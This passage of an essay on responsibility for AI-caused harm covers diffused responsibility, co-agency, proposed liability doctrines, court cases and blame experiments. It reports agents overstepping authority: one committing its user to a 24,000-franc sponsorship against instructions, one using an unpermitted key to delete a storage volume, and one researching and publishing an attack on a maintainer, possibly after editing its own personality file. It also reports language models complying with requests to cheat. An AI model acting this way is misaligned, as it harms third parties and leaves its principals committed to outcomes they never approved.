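So far we have considered two candidates for who makes the judgement, mainly the doctor but also the assistant. Bleher and Braun think there are many more. Their example is a "digital tumour board", a system meant to support the panel of specialists who plan a breast cancer patient's treatment. It is trained on physicians' past decisions, and it scores radiotherapy, surgery and drug treatment by how likely physicians would be to choose each. It also lists similar earlier patients. A clinician who chooses the treatment it scores highest is in a sense following a summary of what hundreds of other clinicians once decided, though none of them judged this patient and some may have been wrong in the same way.

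They call the result diffused responsibility, meaning that several parties are plausible candidates for it. They trace the diffusion at three levels:

- Causal: an error may come from the training data, the algorithm, the way someone entered a patient's details or the way the clinician read the score, and it can be very hard to find out which.
- Moral: the clinician, the developer, the hospital and others may each have had some control or knowledge, but perhaps not enough to carry the responsibility alone.
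- Legal: in a German hospital, the head physician answers for the department and the management for staff and equipment, while a patient can also sue the attending physician personally.

Bleher and Braun regard a responsibility gap as badly managed diffusion of responsibility, and therefore avoidable. They propose building in ways to monitor and control clinical AI systems, involving patients and clinicians in the design, and setting up "fault management", including places to complain and ways to share the cost of harm. In the steroid case, a shared fund could pay the man without anyone first having to establish whether his doctor had checked the recommendation, deferred to it or merely clicked to accept it.

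Bleher and Braun's approach is much better at finding candidates for responsibility than at choosing between them. If the developer, the hospital and the doctor each say that another had more control, a longer list of candidates doesn't help the man, and people may blame the doctor only because she was nearest. Bleher and Braun admit that their account cannot determine who should finally be held responsible. Adding parties also doesn't change what any of them intended. The developer may share responsibility for the damaged valve without having intended anything for this patient.

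Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, go further and hold that agency belongs to networks of people and machines and arises from the relations between them. They call this "co-agency" and illustrate it with Noah, a boy in a composite case from child psychiatry. Noah began washing his hands carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic and eventually could not stop. A wristband now measures his heart rate and skin conductance and gently signals him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he learned in therapy to resist the urge.

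Kropp and Renner observe that Noah's compulsive washing is fairly automatic, whereas responding to the wristband's signal takes him considerable mental effort. The wristband is supposed to give him back some of his freedom to choose, but it can also change people's goals. If it shows the family which situations upset Noah, they may start avoiding those situations, although his therapists want him to face them. This change can happen without anyone deciding on it. A hospital's assistant could affect doctors similarly if they gradually stopped ordering tests that it never recommended.

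They conclude from this that assigning responsibility to single components of the network, or dividing it up in advance, is ineffective. They offer seven guidelines instead. Those who build and run such systems should keep them open to revision, watch how their use spreads, check that they still work when the setting changes, keep testing assumptions about causes, look for unintended effects, take precautions against errors that spread, and design for people. Under these guidelines, therapists should stay able to assess a patient both with and without the sensor data. This is especially useful for doctors who work with an assistant, because a doctor who can no longer diagnose polymyalgia unaided cannot really check a recommendation, whatever the software shows her.

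But the account does not explain intention well. Kropp and Renner call automated systems more purposive than most human behaviour because they run on if-then rules. By that standard, a thermostat would be more purposive than a person making lunch. Noah depends on his wristband, parents and therapists, but the intention to resist the urge still seems to be his, much as it would be if a friend had tapped him on the shoulder.

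Responsibility can still be divided among people who depend on one another. A surgeon relies on the people who sterilise her instruments, yet a hospital can usually find out who skipped a step. Kropp and Renner themselves say that people can deliberately change technology while technology cannot change itself, that responsibility cannot readily be delegated to AI, and that particular people always authorise its introduction. These statements are more helpful than the claim that responsibility belongs to the network. In the steroid case, they point to whoever connected an assistant that could not read scanned letters to a ward that still receives them from family doctors.

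## Whose act is it when an agent chooses the means while its user is away?

A doctor who accepts the top diagnosis on a list could at least have read it first, but a user who is asleep cannot stop an agent from acting. In early 2026, two agents working unattended caused trouble, one for its own user and the other for a stranger. The public record shows fairly well what each user had asked for.

### A sponsorship at Davos

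One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny start-up in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event and texted them to try to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people he would like to meet. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but it had also agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship, which he could not afford. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

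Heyneman had authorised the agent to approach strangers and negotiate for him, but he had not authorised the sponsorship, which The Star reports went against his instructions. Andrew Lee, whose company makes Tasklet, the platform Heyneman used, told CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. For example, an instruction to get a speaking slot would conflict with one to spend little if the only slots left were for sale. It was easy to foresee that someone might ask for money, because conferences often sell sponsorships. Nobody seems to have considered what the agent should do if that happened while Heyneman was asleep.

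The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, but he would have rejected it at a glance, so it is hard to call it part of his plan. The engineer's storage volume was gone regardless of whose act the deletion was, but Heyneman owes nothing unless the promise to pay counts as his. When one person negotiates for another, courts ask whether the person being represented authorised the deal or led the other side to believe so, not what the negotiator privately intended.

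### An attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and maintainers decide which changes to accept. In February 2026 he rejected a change that an agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted to make the library faster. He explains in his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. The agent responded to the rejection by researching him and publishing a 1,100-word attack on him. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

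The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and, in a statement Shambaugh quotes, described the agent as a kind of social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for building agents, and its job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It also had instructions to blog frequently about its work and document its dealings on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. When it told the operator about a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they did not order the attack or read it before the agent published it. After the agent reported negative feedback, they told it to "act more professional". They kept it running for six days after the attack and have not explained why.

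The agent also had a personality file, SOUL.md, which described it as a "scientific programming God". Under the file's instructions, the agent was to have strong opinions, champion free speech, not stand down if it was right, and not be an "asshole". Both the operator and the agent could edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared. The agent may therefore have written some of its own instructions.

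It is still uncertain whether the agent acted alone. In his post on the forensic evidence, Shambaugh reports that it was active for 59 hours, day and night, and published the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that the agent was running by itself, but the operator could still have sent it an instruction during those eight hours. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval at 75%, that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and that there was no agent at all at 5%. If the operator directed it, they intended the attack, and the question of intention is largely settled. The question is harder in the case Shambaugh thinks most likely, where the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval.

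In that case, the operator had authorised the agent to blog about its work and to answer maintainers without asking. They could easily have foreseen that maintainers would reject some of its code, and that an agent with this personality file would argue. Shambaugh thinks that if the operator wrote the file much as it stands, the attack was predictable, even if unintended. But he notes that nobody had seen this type of attack before, and the operator may never have considered that the agent would research a critic's personal history. Operators who write "Don't stand down" from now on will have less of an excuse, because they can learn from this case.

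### Yao's proposal

Yao (2026) uses both incidents as test cases in *Acting with AI*, a paper that proposes how American courts should divide liability when an agent causes harm. The paper's legal doctrines are existing law about people. Yao proposes applying them to agents but has not yet tested the proposal against decided cases.

Yao thinks courts should read the interaction log and find the point where the run departed from what the user had authorised, because it is futile to look for the user's intention in an underspecified instruction or the agent's intention inside a neural network. Yao uses Bratman's conditions for acting together only as a checklist of what can go wrong. Yao denies that agents meet these conditions, and says that they create a "functional illusion" of cooperation on which users then rely.

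Yao sorts interactions by who plans what:

| Interaction | Who plans | Yao's example | Matching doctrine | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person controls each step | A calculator or a search query | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning, with the AI following the person | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps | The Davos sponsorship | The independent contractor | The developer, or whoever deployed the agent, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
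| Joint planning, with the person following the AI | The AI recommends and the person carries it out | Lawyers who filed court cases that ChatGPT had invented | Professional reliance | The professional, unless the system hid how uncertain it was |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues something the person never endorsed | A companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm in a vulnerable user | An employee's departure from the job | The developer |

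Under the contractor doctrine, liability depends on who controls how the work is done. A homeowner who hires a roofer is generally not liable if the roofer carelessly drops a tile on a passer-by, because the roofer decides how to do the work. By contrast, an employer who tells staff how to do their jobs is liable for their carelessness. Heyneman chose none of the agent's contacts, messages or terms, so Yao treats him like the homeowner.

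Professional reliance covers cases like the steroid prescription. A doctor who follows a radiologist's reading must question it if it makes no sense, but the radiologist must not present a guess as a finding. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The court sanctioned the lawyers for failing in their own duty to check. Yao would also ask how the system had presented the citations. If it presented them as real cases it had looked up, its developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it labelled them as unverified and the lawyers ignored the label, most of the fault would be theirs.

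In a similar episode, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. According to Shambaugh, the reporter then apologised and took responsibility.

The last doctrine is called "frolic and detour". An employer is liable if a delivery driver hits someone while going a few streets out of the way for a coffee, which is a detour, but not if the driver has taken the van to the coast for the weekend, which is a frolic. Yao treats a drifting agent as being on a frolic, so the user is not liable. Instead, the developer is strictly liable for building a system that could drift without checking back, which means nobody has to prove the developer was careless.

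### The four questions

To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step does so if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

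If the step was a means to an existing goal, even an unauthorised means, the case is joint planning. If it wasn't, or if the agent adopted a new final aim without proposing it to the user, the case is drift. The fourth answer determines only whether the agent should have asked first.

| Question | Davos | The attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set by a person? | Yes: a speech or meetings | Yes: fixing bugs and blogging about it |
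| A means to that goal? | Yes: the sponsorship came with the slot | Disputable |
| Within its permissions? | Negotiating was, but the payment went against instructions | Blogging was, but nobody had approved an attack |
| High-risk step without confirmation? | Yes: a large financial commitment | Yes: damaging public claims about a third party |

The sponsorship is therefore joint planning. Heyneman would not be liable for a means he neither controlled nor approved. Lee's company might be liable if its product let an agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts, he would share the fault. Lee recommends a similar safeguard for email, letting a bot draft any number of messages but not send any without checking. In Heyneman's case, the agent would have had to wait until morning.

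Yao divides the attack into stages. The operator's delegation of the work was joint planning. The case moved towards drift when the agent turned criticism of its code into an attack on a person. Publishing the attack was again a joint planning problem, because the agent took a step with legal consequences without anyone confirming it. The operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

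The engineer's agent is much like Heyneman's. It used the key to clear up the test environment, without permission and without asking.

### A contractor that nobody can sue

The passer-by who cannot sue the homeowner can sue the roofer, who may well have insurance. An AI agent has no money, and no court treats it as someone who can be sued. If courts applied the contractor rule to agents and changed nothing else, they would take away the victim's claim against the user without replacing it.

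Yao avoids this by passing the claim to the developer or deployer, whom Yao compares with someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools. But the shop that sold the roofer a sound ladder does not become liable because the homeowner isn't. The contractor analogy only supports sparing the user, so Yao needs a separate argument for holding the developer liable. The Davos case offers a good one, since a single company built the product and could have added a spending cap for all its customers at once.

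That argument is much weaker for MJ Rathbun. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. OpenClaw is free software that anyone can modify, and the personality file came partly from the operator and perhaps partly from the agent. Only the operator put all this together. A homeowner merely hires a roofer, but the operator assembled the agent and sent it to work on other people's projects. Yao's framework can hold the operator liable for deploying the agent, but the contractor rule would then play no part.

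Contractor law does fit in one respect, because American courts can hold a client liable for choosing a contractor carelessly or for hiring one to do unusually dangerous work. Letting an agent with that personality file deal with volunteers unsupervised looks like a careless choice, whether or not the operator controlled what the agent wrote.

The agent itself argued in a GitHub comment that an operator is not like a boss, because a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. Shambaugh thought the comment confused, since the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself. The agent was certainly wrong about the operator, who could have removed "Don't stand down" from the file, taken away the blog or switched the agent off. That is more power than any boss has over an employee, though the operator wasn't using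 it on the night of the attack.

A more practical difficulty is that the operator is anonymous, so Shambaugh does not know whom he would sue. Yao accepts that the framework also can't compensate anyone when the liable party has no money, and suggests insurance or a compensation fund for those cases. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a party that kept poor logs or withheld them, but a court can do that only once it has a defendant. Apart from the activity on GitHub, the operator holds any logs of the attack that still exist.

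### Drift or bad means?

The answer to the second question is disputable because the attack can be read in at least two ways. Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If so, it was a means to the agent's goal, and an ugly one that people also use. The attack can also be traced more directly to the agent's instructions to blog about its dealings on GitHub, which included the rejection. On either reading, this was joint planning with a badly chosen means. But if the agent was retaliating, it had adopted a new aim that nobody gave it, and the case is drift.

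The log may not show whether the agent drifted or chose bad means, because the agent writes the "declared subgoals" itself. An agent that had recorded "draw attention to unfair reviewing" could connect fixing bugs to almost any action. A better test would be to rerun the episode in a copy where another maintainer had already accepted the code. If the agent still published the attack, it was not trying to get the code accepted. But this is close to the test for intention that Ward and colleagues propose, and Yao had hoped to avoid such a test. At least in this case, whether the agent drifted or chose bad means depends on what it was trying to do.

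The line between an ordinary run and a frolic matters less than Yao's framework suggests. Yao says that when an agent goes on a frolic, the user's liability "detaches entirely". But that idea comes from employment, where the employer starts out liable for the employee's carelessness. A homeowner was never liable for the roofer's carelessness, so if users are like homeowners, they have no such liability to lose. Yao uses the homeowner analogy for ordinary runs and the employment analogy for runs that go astray, and the two start from different assumptions about the user's liability.

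The classification matters more to developers, whom Yao would hold strictly liable for drift. But the defect Yao finds in a drifting agent is that it has no way to check its course against what the user wanted, and the defect in the Davos agent was that it had no check before it agreed to pay. In both cases a court would end up considering whether the agent should have stopped and asked somebody, which is the fourth question. An investigator can usually answer that question from the log, without deciding what the agent was trying to do.

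### Did the absent user accept the risk?

People who let agents work overnight know that something may go wrong. Kyle Wild, a software engineer who has agents pay his parking tickets and text friends and restaurants, told the reporters of the Davos story that human employees make mistakes too. That attitude is reasonable for his own parking tickets, but less so when a mistake leads a restaurant to hold a table for a party that isn't coming, because the restaurant never agreed to take that risk.

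In American law, the defence of assumption of risk can defeat a claim by someone who knowingly accepted a danger. Yao would let developers use this defence, or argue that the user was partly at fault, when a user has knowingly switched on unattended operation. The user's choice must have been informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. In Yao's view, a user who allows an agent to "send replies autonomously" has not permitted it to invent defamatory claims about a third party, and a system that treats the setting as permission to do so is still defective.

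Going to bed is therefore weak evidence that Heyneman accepted the risk of a $31,000 bill. The evidence would be much stronger if the product had warned him that the agent could commit him to payments and he had then turned that ability on. If he told the agent not to spend money, he was trying to rule out the risk he supposedly accepted.

The operator's choice is different because the harm fell on Shambaugh. Nobody can accept a risk on a stranger's behalf, so "you respond, dont ask me" does not excuse the operator. If anything, it counts against them, because the agent had been bringing them maintainers' comments, which gave them a chance to step in, and they told it to stop. Heyneman may never have had such a chance. The operator still did not intend the attack, but they deliberately gave up a good opportunity to prevent it.

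### The law as it stands

California is the clearest example of a legislature that has dealt with the question directly. In October 2025 the governor signed AB 316 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), which is now California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

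The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains the worry behind it. Defendants can sometimes escape liability if an independent force broke the causal chain between their conduct and the harm, and a company might claim that its AI system's decision was such a force. The analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive" because nobody had yet tested this defence in court. In its example, a company skips safety tests on its navigation software, and a car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win by showing that the design or testing was at fault, regardless of what the software "decided".

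TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill risked making companies strictly liable. The final text partly addresses this, since defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that another person or entity was partly to blame. Lee's company could not defend itself against Heyneman by arguing that the agent had acted alone, but it could argue that his instructions conflicted. California reduces compensation in proportion to fault, so if a court put 40% of the fault on Heyneman, he would recover €2,400 of a €4,000 loss. The court could not assign any of that 40% to the agent, which is presumably neither a person nor an entity.

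The defence of foreseeability gives an operator more room to argue. MJ Rathbun's operator could not tell a Californian court that the agent did it by itself, but could say that nobody would have expected an agent to research and attack a maintainer. The two arguments sound nearly the same, but the second is about the operator, so the court would examine the personality file and the five-word replies to see what a sensible person would have expected. It would not have to decide whether the agent had intended anything.

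Air Canada had already tried something close to the autonomy defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Its chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Because the decision rested on what the airline should have done, the tribunal did not need to ask what the chatbot meant.

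The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas the Davos agent chose its own means. But the decision's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Yao's. Heyneman sent an agent to speak for him and a businessman relied on what it wrote, so from the businessman's side, Heyneman looks more like Air Canada than like a homeowner who hires a roofer.

Some legal rules do require a court to find a state of mind. For example, a contract may be void if one side made a serious mistake and the other side knew it. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to apply this rule to trades between computer programs. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had cut off its supply of market prices, and B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. The programmer had set that price as a fallback for when no market data was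 available. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake.

The majority held that the programs had no knowledge, so the court had to consider what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not known that anyone would trade by mistake at that price, so B2C2 won. The majority could rely on the programmer's knowledge because the program was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so what it did could be traced to a choice he had made.

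An agent built on a language model has no such programmer. The people who made Tasklet had presumably never heard of the Swiss businessman, and Heyneman was asleep, so a court would find that neither knew anything about the sponsorship when the agent agreed to it. Shambaugh would face the same difficulty in a defamation case if the court treated him as a public figure. He would then have to show that someone published the claims knowing they were false or not caring whether they were, and the operator had not read them. His best argument might be that telling an agent to publish without asking amounts to not caring whether what it publishes is false.

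The dissenting judge in *Quoine* instead asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the price. In the Davos case, a court could similarly ask whether a reasonable organiser would have believed that the founder of a tiny start-up had agreed to pay 24,000 francs. The answer might depend on whether the businessman knew that he was negotiating with a machine.

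## Whom do people blame, and do users feel responsible themselves?

A court would apply a legal rule to decide who should pay for the Davos sponsorship, but customers, managers and colleagues who hear about such an incident mostly judge for themselves who was at fault. Psychologists have begun to measure these judgments, and to ask how responsible people feel when an AI system acts for them or with them.

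### A bank team's mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a team that processes loan applications at a bank, made up of either two employees or an employee and an AI system. An audit finds that the team has done something wrong, but nothing indicates which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100. Some imagined being the employee, and others judged from outside.

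The table gives the employee's average share. The effect size, d, is the difference between averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| What the team did | Who judged | Share with a human colleague | Share with an AI system | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against applicants (first experiment) | The employee | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| Falsified clients' finances | An observer | 51 | 65 | 0.71 |
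| Put wrong numbers on files | An observer | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| Lent more than clients could repay | The employee | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| Discriminated against applicants (fourth experiment) | An observer | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |
| Discriminated against applicants (fourth experiment) | The employee | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, the employee received more of the responsibility when the other member was an AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues call this AI-induced human responsibility. People can show this effect without blaming themselves more than the machine. In the first experiment, participants paired with an AI system took slightly less than half of the responsibility, and those paired with a colleague took even less.

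The proposed mechanism is perceived autonomy, or how free each member seems to make its own choices. If people think an AI system works within limits that others set, the employee looks like the only member who could have questioned or overruled a decision. In the second experiment, participants rated the employee's autonomy relative to the other member much higher when that member was an AI system than when it was a colleague. This difference statistically accounts for about 5 points of the 12-point rise in the employee's share. Nyilasy and colleagues also tested whether people took the blame because AI threatened their self-worth, or blamed the AI system less because they saw less of a mind in it. Neither explained the effect.

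The evidence for autonomy is weaker than it looks, because participants rated it just after assigning responsibility. Someone who had blamed the employee might have credited her with more freedom to be consistent. The slider also had only two ends, so a participant who thought that software cannot be responsible, and wanted to blame the bank or the software's supplier, could only assign that blame to the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues say that an even split would have been the right answer, since nothing incriminated either member, but that holds only if an AI system can bear half of the responsibility.

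### When the machine chooses the crime

A better test of autonomy is to vary how much the AI system decides. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, did this with about 160 people in the UK and the US. Each person read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated how much the user and the AI system were to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

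| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose to hack bank accounts | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| It decided by itself to seek money and to hack bank accounts | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

An earlier experiment with 50 people used only the second story and had a similar result, 45 for the user and 78 for the AI system.

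Participants blamed whichever party had chosen the hacking. Setting an innocent goal seems to have added almost nothing to the user's blame, which was practically the same when the AI system set its own goal. This looks like the opposite of the bank team result, but Carro and Lagnado's participants knew who had chosen the illegal means. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants did not, and may have assumed that the human had more influence over the choice. If so, people who read the interaction log of the deleted volume might blame the engineer less than people who heard only that she and an agent had lost the data.

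Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles. When an AI system told a person to make money and the person chose to hack bank accounts, the person received an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that made the same choice. So people can blame an AI system more than its user and still judge it more leniently than they would judge a human in its place.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that participants blamed AI and human bail advisers to a similar degree. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which covers the US, Japan and Germany, found that people held a human-robot team about as responsible as a team of two humans for harm in a military setting. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that people who see a mind in an AI system are more likely to blame it, and warned that this could make AI a convenient scapegoat.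 Nyilasy and colleagues found no such link, but they asked how people divide responsibility within a team, not how much they blame an AI system overall.

### Blame and desert

Two further experiments by Carro and Lagnado show why such ratings can't settle who deserves the blame. One added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI system, and their ratings of the user fell. That may be reasonable, since the developer's negligence was new information. The other experiment split the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame dropped from 50 to 28, although the user had done exactly the same thing. The blame a user deserves can't depend on how many parts the software has, so at least one of those figures must be a poor guide to it.

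Vignettes also leave out much of what happens after an incident at work. Participants receive a short list of agreed facts and, like the mock jurors who judged radiologists, already know that someone was harmed. After the PocketOS deletion, the customer and the cloud provider disagreed about some of the facts, and both had money or a reputation to protect. An employee may be much more willing to add ten points of responsibility on a slider than to accept responsibility in a meeting about her job. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people say about responsibility, not whether those people then report errors, apologise or accept a penalty.

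### A crash with one option left

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen showed six actions, but a decision aid greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how morally responsible they, the AI system and its developer were, on seven-point scales.

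People with only one available action felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. The number of actions accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's ranked answers, a large effect. It did not change their judgements of the developer. Faas and colleagues say in their summary that it did not change judgements of the AI system either, but their results include a small difference between people with one action and people with six.

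Nobody could have prevented the last crash, but people who had a choice of actions still felt more responsible for it, so the feeling seems to depend on having had a choice. Another possible explanation is that people who had already crashed a drone through their own choice were readier to blame themselves for the last crash, since the groups with more actions had also made more mistakes in the first nine videos.

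Participants left with one action could still reject it, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions. An engineer who can only approve an agent's next command or abandon the job is in a similar position. Her employer may have made her responsible for overseeing the agent, but she may not feel responsible. In the experiment, the group with one action felt least responsible but made the best decisions, because until the last video the aid always left a correct action available.

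### Asking for profit without asking for lies

Feeling less responsible may also change what people ask a machine to do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a game in which participants rolled a die in private and received one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways.

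| How the participant gave the reports | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The odds of honesty were almost 13 times higher for the first two methods together than for the last two. A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same percentages.

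Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how cheating harms a person's self-image. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid seeing that this is a lie, but turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the false reporting to the machine and later claim not to have known what it would do.

Whether a person who turns the dial intends the lies depends on what they understand. The payment was the number reported, so the machine could raise it only by reporting falsely. A participant who realised this and chose profit was relying on false reports as a means, and therefore intended them as much as someone who wrote the rule. This participant could not succeed without the lies, unlike Anscombe's man at the pump, who did not need anyone to die. So a person who gives a vague goal can intend an outcome without stating it. Other participants may have set the dial without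 thinking about where the extra money would come from. They intended the profit and at most avoided finding out about the lies.

The percentages don't distinguish people who had not thought about the lies from people who wanted them but pretended otherwise. An experiment could try to separate the two groups by showing participants a message before the machine ran, such as "The machine will report a 6 whatever you roll", and letting them change the setting. People who had not thought about the lies might change it, but so might people who had wanted them, because they could no longer pretend otherwise.

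The engineer's instruction was also vague, but there are many legitimate ways to clear up a test environment, so the vagueness is no evidence that she wanted the agent to use somebody else's key. It would be different if she had known that every remaining volume was locked and had told the agent to delete them anyway.

In later experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating in the die game, and they asked machines for it about as often as they asked people. But the machines complied more often. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though they earned more by complying. Four language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die game and about 60% in a game about declaring taxable income. Ending the user's instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting reduced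 the models' compliance most, and general reminders about fairness were less effective.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all old by the end of 2026, so these rates may be a poor guide to current agents. It still matters that a human go-between has to decide whether to take part in the lie. A person who delegates to a machine that always complies loses that check, because no one else is involved who might have second thoughts.

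### The feeling of having done it

Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's actions, and events through them, the sense of agency. They can measure it directly by asking people about it, or indirectly through temporal binding, the tendency to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Many researchers take stronger binding as a sign of a stronger unreflective feeling of agency.

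Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, applied both methods to people who give a computer an instruction. In the larger of two experiments, with 47 people in the analysis, participants pressed an arrow key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right" to match, and a ghost on the screen moved that way to collect points. Participants judged the interval between the key and the voice as shorter than it was, but not the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement. But when asked, they mostly said that they had caused the movement. In another condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction, and they mostly said that they had not caused the movement.

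So people may feel little immediate agency over what a computer does at their command, but if the command was specific, they may still conclude on reflection that they caused it. This fits the engineer, who gave no instruction about keys or volumes and would probably say that she didn't delete anything. But the comparison is loose, because the computer picked the direction at random, while her agent chose steps towards a goal she had set. The experiment also had no condition in which people moved the ghost directly, so it can't show how much the computer's involvement reduced their feeling of agency.

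Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, had people stop a growing circle before it turned red and cost them points. Participants sometimes worked alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a program that might stop the circle first. Even when they stopped the circle themselves, they reported less control if Bobby could have done it. Their average rating fell from 69 to 63 out of 100 among 123 people (d = 0.28), and from 72 to 62 among 102 people (d = 0.58). When Bobby could only watch, ratings were about the same as when participants worked alone.

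Temporal binding moved in the opposite direction and was slightly stronger with Bobby. Le and colleagues suggest that people track their own actions more closely when someone else could be the cause. The ratings are easier to interpret because researchers disagree about what binding measures. Some have found binding for involuntary movements, which suggests it reflects perceived causes more than intentions.

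The loss of control may have little to do with AI. Dolan (2026) notes in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* that Le and colleagues included no human partner for comparison. In experiments reported in the thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, people felt less in control with a partner, whether they believed it was a person, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

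All these tasks last seconds, while people use AI assistants for months. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked to a companion chatbot called Day for a month. Participants said that control shifted between them and Day from one turn to the next, and one said the chatbot had "a mind of its own". They did not know at first that the researchers had given Day a strategy for each conversation. Learning this made some feel more in control and left others disenchanted. A user's sense of control is therefore an uncertain guide to who is setting the goals.

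### How language models divide the blame

A company might also ask an AI assistant to review an incident and say who was at fault. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' judgements with people's. In the task, two contestants try to lift a box together, and the model or person judging them knows how strong each contestant is, how hard each tried and how much force each exerted.

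Suppose the box needs 6 units of force. Ann can exert at most 2 and does, while Ben can exert 10 but exerts only 3, so the lift fails. People would mostly blame Ben, because they consider both how hard the contestants tried and how hard they could have tried. A judge who looks only at force would blame Ann slightly more, because she contributed less.

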